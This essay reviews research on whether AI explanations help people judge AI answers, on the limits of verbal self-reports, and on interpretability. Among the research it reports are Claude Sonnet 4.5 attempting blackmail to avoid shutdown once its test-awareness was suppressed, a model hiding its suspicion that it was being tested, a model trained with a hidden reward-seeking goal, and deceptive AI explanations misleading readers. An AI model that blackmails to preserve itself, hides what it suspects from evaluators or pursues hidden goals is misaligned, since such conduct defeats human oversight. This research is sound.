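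People working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The four groups with AI help solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them, so neither the written explanation nor the heatmap clearly helped more than the AI's answer alone. When the AI was wrong, people with the written explanation found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the probabilities. With 20 people in each group, the differences between the groups were not quite statistically significant.

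### More confident, but no better at spotting errors

In a separate experiment with 27 people, Cohen and colleagues revealed the help for each visual puzzle in stages. This let them separate the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of its explanation, which was either text or a heatmap:

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
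| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanation made people slightly more confident but no more accurate, whereas the AI's answer improved their accuracy without raising their confidence. Even a small rise in unjustified confidence can affect people's decisions. In the same experiment, when the AI's answer differed from a person's own, each extra point of confidence before seeing it went with about 42% lower odds of switching to it.

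Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied the effect of an explanation's length. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The questions were hard enough that most participants had to judge by the explanation.

With ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, they would have rated the right one as more likely to be correct about 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants didn't see, would have ranked the right answer higher about 75–78% of the time. Those probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

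In a second experiment, people saw answers with a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. People were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in those with none, and most confident in those with a long one. But on the same measure, they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, so the extra text made them more confident without helping them recognise errors.

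All of these answers also included a phrase such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure", and people took notice of it. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal probability, people's estimates were closer to the truth and distinguished better between right and wrong answers. A short phrase that reflected the model's real uncertainty helped readers more than a hundred-word explanation did.

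Even so, matching the phrase to the model's uncertainty didn't make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. When they rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time and the model's 39%.

An explanation's tone could also affect how people use it. Marusich and colleagues tested this with 320 people, who judged either whether a school student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

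None of the explanations measurably changed accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. The extremely persuasive style made people slower to decide and didn't make them follow the AI any more often than the neutral one did, perhaps because they found it unconvincing.

If an AI is right 70% of the time, following it more often should improve people's accuracy, as long as the extra agreement is spread evenly over its right and wrong predictions. An exploratory analysis suggests that it wasn't, because agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as agreement with right ones, so people with explanations became less selective about when to follow the AI.

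Other kinds of text can raise confidence too. In a fact-checking experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who reached the wrong verdict still had an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who read an AI's explanation were less confident than those who read retrieved passages about the claim. Reading relevant text may be enough to make people more confident, whoever wrote it.

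### Accepting wrong answers

In Kim and colleagues' main experiment, 308 people answered eight hard yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta was right half of the time. Its answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both:

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Their own accuracy |
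|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of people's accuracy when Theta was right and their accuracy when it was wrong. People accepted wrong answers so often partly because the researchers picked questions most people get wrong on their own.

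Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. People rated the justifications for wrong and right answers almost equally, at 5.51 and 5.52 out of 7. Explanations also made people less interested in asking follow-up questions. After a wrong answer, 65% wanted to ask one when they saw no explanation or sources, but only 28% did when they saw an explanation.

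Overreliance can increase while people's overall accuracy improves, as it did here. The benefit would be larger with a more accurate AI. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have been about 63% with the answer alone and 72% with an explanation. A company that only wants more right answers might reasonably add explanations. But if a person's job is to catch the AI's mistakes, explanations make them worse at it. In this experiment, people caught 22% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 17% with one.

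Sources worked better, because they made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. These sources were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of sources from AI systems. Most people (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't click. Some of that difference may be because careful people are more likely to click.

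Some of the explanations also contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and South America's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Contradictions helped people reject wrong answers, although they still accepted most of them. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so the result could depend on those particular questions.

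People can also use AI to mislead others deliberately. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people rate news headlines or trivia from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants could change each rating after seeing an AI's verdict, which was deceptive about half the time. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. The trivia results need some caution because one of the paper's examples of a deceptive explanation is that an aircraft's "black box" is bright orange, which is true.

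For false headlines, a deceptive verdict alone raised belief by an estimated 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. Deceptive explanations also lowered belief in true headlines more than a deceptive verdict alone did.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This could be because the rating scale left more room for deceptive explanations to change ratings, even if they were no more convincing. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, but can move down three after a deceptive one. The comparison with verdicts alone is better evidence, because there the AI pushes ratings in the same direction with and without the explanation.

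Deceptive explanations had no detectably different effect on people who scored higher on a test of reflection, which measures whether people resist an obvious but wrong first answer. People who claimed to know more about a headline's topic were, if anything, more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. Belief in false headlines was about 0.35 points lower when the stated reason wouldn't have supported the verdict even if the reason were true.

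### When the explanation makes checking easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, are more hopeful. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If an explanation takes as much work to check as the original task, people have little reason to check it, so they accept the answer or do the task themselves. In many earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as answering the question. An explanation that makes checking much easier should therefore reduce overreliance.

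In one study, people had to decide which of four exits was the true way out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the 340 people in the first experiment also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so people could check the suggestion by following the line.

The drawn route made no difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 squares, where people could easily find the exit themselves, but reduced it in the largest mazes, of 50 by 50. The researchers had also expected an effect in the 25-by-25 mazes but didn't find one, so the explanation may have to save people a lot of work before it changes what they do. In later experiments, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check, and people relied less on wrong answers when they earned more for being right.

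The researchers also wrote the route as a list of directions in words, such as "left, up, right, up", to make the explanation harder to check. The list gave every step of the route in the drawing, but the reader had to trace each one on the maze to find out whether it hit a wall, so words were a poor medium for this task.

Words did much better in Cohen and colleagues' third experiment, with 80 people and logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. As with the puzzles, the AI was right on six questions out of ten:

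| Help | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who read the AI's explanations accepted more of its right answers and also corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to do better than the 60% they would have scored by always following the AI. This is the strongest evidence among these experiments that a written explanation can improve people's judgement, because if the explanations had only increased trust in the AI, people would have corrected fewer of its wrong answers.

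An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text. With a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate sentences about shapes back into a picture. This difference fits the idea that explanations help when they make checking easier, but Cohen and colleagues didn't measure how much effort checking took. The explanations also came from different AI models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the visual puzzles and ChatGPT-5 for the LSAT questions, so the LSAT explanations may just have been better.

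Each LSAT group had only 20 people, so the result needs repeating. The paper also gives identical test statistics for the differences in accuracy and in corrected errors, so one of them is probably a mistake.

Other results fit the same account. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, nobody could work out from a student's age, absences and study time whether the student had passed, so readers could not check an explanation based on those facts. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they could spot a contradiction or follow a link. However, of these researchers, only Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately varied how hard an explanation was to check.

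Explanations of a model's own workings can be hard to check. Suppose a model rates a patient as high risk and explains that it gave most weight to blood pressure. A doctor can judge whether that makes medical sense, but nothing in the patient's file shows whether the model actually weighed blood pressure most heavily. To find out, the doctor would have to change the recorded blood pressure and run the model again, and most people who read an explanation won't do that.

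### Why people accept weak reasons

Danry and colleagues attribute part of the effect of explanations to a finding in psychology that people sometimes respond more to the presence of a reason than to its content. In a 1978 study by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, someone asked to go first at a photocopier. When the favour was small, 60% of people agreed to a request with no reason, and 94% agreed when the reason was "because I'm in a rush". Nearly as many, 93%, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", even though that is true of everyone waiting for a photocopier.

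The empty reason didn't help when the favour was large: 24% of people agreed, the same as with no reason, while 42% agreed when the person asking said they were in a rush. People seem to have considered the reason once the favour was large enough to matter to them. A partial replication by Folkes in 1985 found that the content of a reason could make a difference even when the favour was small, so people don't simply react to the word "because".

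These later results are compatible with Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, since people pay more attention to an explanation when more depends on it. Doctors and loan officers have more to lose from being wrong than online participants who earn a few dollars for judging headlines, so they might read explanations more critically. But they might also be busier and see hundreds of explanations a week, most of them for correct answers, which would give them less reason to check each one.

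Another finding may help explain why readers feel that they understand. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out, step by step, how some of these devices work. Afterwards, people lowered their ratings, because they had found gaps in their knowledge while writing. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

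Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their knowledge of devices more than their knowledge of simple facts, and judged their knowledge of procedures and film plots much more accurately. They suggested this is partly because people can see many of a device's parts and mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. An explanation of an AI system may have a similar effect, because it names a few factors and connects them in a sentence without showing how the model combines them. This is an analogy, though, since Rozenblit and Keil's participants were judging what they already knew, not a text they had just read.

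If the analogy holds, it matters when researchers ask readers how well they understand. Hong and Roth's volunteers rated their confidence before making each guess and writing down their reasons, so they hadn't yet had to use the explanation. The order was the same with and without explanations, so it can't by itself account for the large rise in confidence. But some of that rise might have disappeared if the volunteers had rated their confidence after trying to justify a prediction.

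## What can words leave out or distort about how an AI system works?

Some critics argue that words are a poor medium for explaining AI systems, however well people write and read them. Better training can still make explanations more accurate, and more careful readers can make better use of them.

### A hundred words for thousands of numbers

The simplest argument concerns capacity. It measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question:

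1. A word from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, so 100 words carry at most about 1,660 bits.
2. An activation of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes 65,536 bits.
3. If two different activations get the same description, a reader can't tell them apart.

Therefore, descriptions of up to 100 words can't capture every possible difference between activations.

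Even if every word were a complete surprise, it would take almost 4,000 words to carry as much information as one activation, from one layer at one token. Real English would take more, because earlier letters make later ones easier to guess. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit per letter, or about 500 bits per 100 words.

An activation stored in 65,536 bits may contain much less information than that. A model computes essentially the same activation whenever it reads the same text, so 50-token prompts can't produce more distinct activations than there are such prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, identifying one of those prompts takes about 830 bits. A hundred words are therefore enough, in principle, to identify the activation that a short prompt produces. They could simply quote the prompt, although that would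 explain nothing to someone who had already read it.

The argument also doesn't show that the lost information matters. If rounding each number from 16 bits to 8 left all of a model's answers unchanged, half of the storage would make no difference to its behaviour. But a description could easily omit whether the model is about to refuse a request, which is a single bit of information.

Descriptions can omit facts they have room for. In one of Dingeto's artificial scenarios, simple classifiers recovered certain facts from the activations 55–72% of the time, but the descriptions stated them correctly only 15–26% of the time. Each fact would have taken only a word or two, so the omissions had more to do with how the verbalizer read the activations than with the limits of English.

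A high fraction of variance explained (FVE) doesn't show that the lost information is unimportant. Suppose an activation has two independent parts. One represents the topic and has a variance of 99. The other is +1 if the model will refuse and −1 if it won't, with equal probability, so it has a variance of 1. A description that captures the topic perfectly but omits the second part has an FVE of 1 − 1/100 = 0.99, yet its reader can only guess whether the model will refuse.

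### What a model can report about itself

Something similar happens in real models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the parts of an activation that Anthropic's Claude models can put into words. For each token in the vocabulary, they found a direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. They did this by calculating

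J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

where h is an activation in a middle layer and h_final is the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one. J shows how a small change in h typically affects h_final, from which the model chooses its next token. The average covers 1,000 texts, so it picks out directions that generally lead to a word, not those that do so only in one unusual prompt. Activations that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, make up what the researchers call the J-space.

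The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another one in its activations. When they swapped only the J-space part, the new choice was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest with the same strength. Yet the J-space part contained only 6–7% of the variance for a typical concept, and the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance of whole activations. A description could therefore have a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.9 and still miss what determines the model's report.

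The researchers selected these directions for their effect on the model's words, so it isn't surprising that they control its reports. More surprisingly, they also affect its silent reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal first. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 questions of this kind, swapping the J-space part of the unspoken step changed the answer as expected 61% of the time, compared with 28% for swapping the rest of that step.

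Other abilities seem to work without the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks each line in about the right place, so it must use some measure of line length. But no number words appeared in its J-space during this task, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't affect where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, number words appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

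If a model can report only what reaches its J-space, and it sometimes acts on information that doesn't, its explanations of its own behaviour will leave out some of the causes, which would be a reason not to rely on them. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might also bypass the J-space if training had reinforced it enough. However, their method looks only for concepts with a one-token name, so a model may be able to report some of what seems to lie outside the J-space.

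The argument is also only about what a model can report, so it doesn't limit what words can express. Researchers had to find by experiment that the model keeps track of the line's length and starts a new line near the usual width. That is a clear explanation in English, even if the model couldn't have supplied it.

### Human words for a machine's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that human words may not fit a model's concepts because people and machines divide up the world differently. A reader who sees the label "sentiment" will think of the human concept, so the label will mislead them wherever the machine's concept differs. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that people need new words for machine concepts.

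Hewitt and colleagues draw some of their evidence from board games. They write that people still don't understand the general idea behind the 37th move that the program AlphaGo made in a 2016 game of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The move surprised experts. Researchers later extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters. This supports the premise that machines can have concepts people lack. But the grandmasters learned from example positions, so new words aren't the only way to convey such concepts.

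Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe any concept by combining existing words, but point out how awkward it would be to talk about houses without the word "house". Their argument therefore shows that existing words are inefficient, a weaker claim than the one in their title. Inefficiency still matters when space is short, because a concept that takes 60 words to describe uses up most of a 100-word description.

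To show how new words might work, the researchers added some to Google's Gemma, training only the list of numbers that represents each new word. One word was meant to make Gemma's answers more varied. Without it, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7 when repeatedly asked for a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more.

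That word helps people control the model. Another was meant to help people understand it, by standing for answers that Gemma rates highly. When the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" this word, Gemma answered effusively. When they asked for one that was "extremely not" this word, it refused to give a recipe. On average, Gemma rated its answers to the first kind of request 3.8 out of 5 and its answers to the second kind 3.2.

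To find out what the new word means, people still have to read Gemma's answers and describe them in ordinary English, for instance as "effusive". Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept isn't the same as understanding it. A new word could still prevent a mistake, because readers won't assume they already know what it means.

Words can also be unclear even when they refer to familiar concepts. Huang and colleagues argue that ambiguity, vagueness and dependence on context make ordinary language risky for technical decisions, and that explanations often need explanations of their own. They discuss the label "years between 2000 and 2003", which may or may not include 2000 and 2003. If a neuron fires on all four years, the label is perfect when read as including both ends, but when read as excluding them it covers only two of the years, so its recall is 50%.

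Huang and colleagues used a short program to decide which texts fit labels about spelling. This removes the ambiguity, but only for concepts someone can define precisely enough to program.

### Does a model "want" or "suspect" anything?

Words for human motives raise a further problem, because they may impose a familiar story on an unfamiliar process. For an NLA, the argument runs as follows:

1. The verbalizer learned its words from human writing, which explains behaviour with words such as "wants", "fears" and "suspects".
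2. Its training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true.
3. Several quite different internal states could lead it to use the same word.

So when a description contains the word "suspects", that alone is weak evidence that the model has anything like a human suspicion.

Šekrst and Geld apply this to Anthropic's evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected a test without mentioning it. They argue that a state representing only how artificial a prompt looks would have passed the same checks. They make a similar point about the experiment where researchers changed the model's choice of numbers by editing a description to say that even numbers earned a penalty. The edit might have changed a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency to give a particular answer.

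They also worry about how people will use such descriptions. Anthropic announced NLAs as a way of "turning Claude's thoughts into text". A regulator who takes this literally might treat a description as testimony, or conclude that a model is safe because no description mentions bad intentions.

One reply is that words for motives are justified if they predict behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this approach the intentional stance. People can predict many of a chess program's moves by assuming it wants to win, even if they know nothing about its code and don't believe it has feelings.

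Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a test in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. When they removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from its activations, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. Someone could have predicted this whether they thought the model had behaved well partly because it suspected a test or thought it had merely learned to be more careful with artificial-looking text.

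To separate the two accounts, researchers need cases where they make different predictions. In the table, "the signal" is whatever measure of suspicion the researchers use:

| Change | If the model suspects a test | If it only detects test-like text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking emails contain a coincidence too convenient to be real | The signal rises | The signal stays low |
| Exam-like text comes with good evidence that a hospital will act on the answer | The signal falls | The signal stays high |
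| The model learns that testers reward the opposite behaviour | Its behaviour changes when the signal is high | Its behaviour stays the same |

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) provides a partial test of whether a model "wants" something. It describes a model trained to have a hidden goal of getting high scores from reward models. The model had read about 52 reward-model biases in training documents and had been trained to act on 47 of them, but it also acted on the other five. We would expect this if the model wanted high scores, but not if it had only learned 47 separate habits. However, we would also expect it if the model tended to do whatever the documents described. Researchers could check this by telling the model that reward models no longer have one of the biases and seeing whether it stops acting on that bias.

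### When several explanations fit

Two explanations can predict behaviour equally well but give different reasons for it. Researchers call a group of similarly accurate models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) applies the idea to explanations.

Li generated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula:

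score = 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × missed payments − 100 × share of credit used

A factor's average influence is its weight multiplied by the average distance of its values from their mean. Inquiries were spread evenly from 0 to 10, so their average distance was 2.5 and their average influence was 15 × 2.5 = 37.5. The average influence was 31.25 for history, 25 for credit use, and 24 for missed payments.

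Li then trained five kinds of model on these scores and used SHAP to estimate how much each factor influenced each model. All five predicted the scores accurately, but their explanations differed. Missed payments had more estimated influence than credit use in one neural network (25.4 versus 22.6) but less in another (22.1 versus 23.7).

The example is less dramatic than the paper's title suggests. For all five models, inquiries mattered most and history second, and the only two factors that changed order had almost equal true influence. Each explanation also described a different model, so each could have been correct for its own model. Li judges explanations by how well they match the relationships in the data, but someone refused a loan by a bank's model needs an explanation of that particular model.

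Li also proves that an explanation can predict well on current cases and fail when the mix of cases changes. Suppose an explanation does worse than the true model by an average of δ for one group, such as self-employed applicants, although their overall errors differ by at most ε. If a share λ of the cases is replaced with cases from that group, the explanation's overall error will exceed the true model's by at least

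λδ − ε

With δ = 0.5, ε = 0.02 and λ = 0.2, the gap is at least 0.08. So even if two explanations seem equally good this year, one may be better than the other next year.

A single decision by a model can also have more than one explanation. Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone with a low income and anyone with three missed payments, and an applicant has both. "Low income" and "missed payments" each predict the refusal correctly. Because either is enough for a refusal, changing only one makes no difference, and an investigator who makes one edit at a time might wrongly conclude that neither matters. If the bank gives only income as the reason, the applicant could find a better-paid job, apply again and be refused for the missed payments.

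In other cases, editing the input can settle the question. If applicants with low incomes nearly always live in certain postcodes, income and postcode may predict refusals equally well, but changing only the postcode would show whether it affects the model's answer. A factor can reasonably be called a reason if changing it, alone or together with other factors, changes the answer, but calling it *the* reason also requires testing the plausible alternatives.

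### Simple models or simplified explanations?

If many models are about equally accurate, developers could choose one that people can read directly. Cynthia Rudin argues for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). An explanation that is simpler than a model must sometimes disagree with it, because otherwise the explanation could replace the model. If an explanation is wrong in 10% of cases and nobody knows which, people can't safely rely on it in any particular case. Rudin concludes that developers should use readable models from the start for decisions such as bail or medical treatment.

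One of Rudin's examples is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula. Anyone can work out what the simple model will predict, and can also object to its use of age and sex.

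The argument is strong where a readable model works well enough, as it often does when the data are a table of facts about people. Li notes that simple models remain competitive in credit scoring. But nobody has found a short list of rules that can translate a novel or write software, so for language models the choice is often between an imperfect explanation and none.

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Will Fleisher argues that simplified explanations of AI systems can provide real understanding even though they misrepresent parts of the system. Scientists often learn in the same way from models they know to be false in some respects. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, yet it helps people understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside.

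This answers Rudin's objection only if people know roughly where an explanation fails. Physicists know that the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate at high pressures and near the point where a gas turns liquid. "Higher blood pressure raises the predicted risk" could be similarly useful if someone has checked which patients it holds for. Confabulation in activation descriptions is different because the false details don't make any pattern clearer. When an NLA description includes a Korean king who isn't in the text, a reader who sees only the description can't tell that this detail is false.

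### Do we expect more of machines than of people?

People's explanations of their own decisions are imperfect too, because people have little insight into how their brains reach decisions. We usually accept the reasons they give anyway. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that we may be holding AI to an unrealistically high standard, and that we should generally ask AI systems for the same kind of practical reasons, not for an account of their inner workings.

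Psychological research supports their premise about people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them when the researchers asked.

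In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, people read about a job applicant and judged her, then reported which facts had influenced them. For most of the judgements, their reports didn't match the facts' real effects but did match the guesses of other people who had only been asked how such facts would affect someone's judgement. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour with the same general theories an outsider would use. Similarly, in Mayne and colleagues' study of self-explanations, explanations from other models gave readers most of the benefit that a model's own explanations did.

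These findings don't justify accepting poor explanations from AI systems. They could equally be a reason to demand better evidence about human decisions, such as a comparison of how a manager treats similar applicants. Our lifetime's experience of how people behave also helps us predict them even when their stated reasons are wrong. We have much less experience of AI systems, and they can fail in ways that no person would.

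An AI system's reasons are also much easier to test than a person's. In minutes, researchers can have a model decide the same case 30 times with one fact changed and no memory of its earlier decisions, which is impossible with a human judge. When a single model makes decisions about millions of people, the effort of testing it is small compared with the harm that a mistaken explanation could do.

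The right standard for an explanation also depends on its purpose. If a bank refuses a loan, "your income is too low for this amount" may be enough for the applicant, as long as the model would approve the loan at a higher income. An auditor who wants to know whether a model behaves well only when it detects a test would need evidence from inside the model or from situations it doesn't recognise as tests, because a model that did this could give the same respectable reasons as one that didn't.
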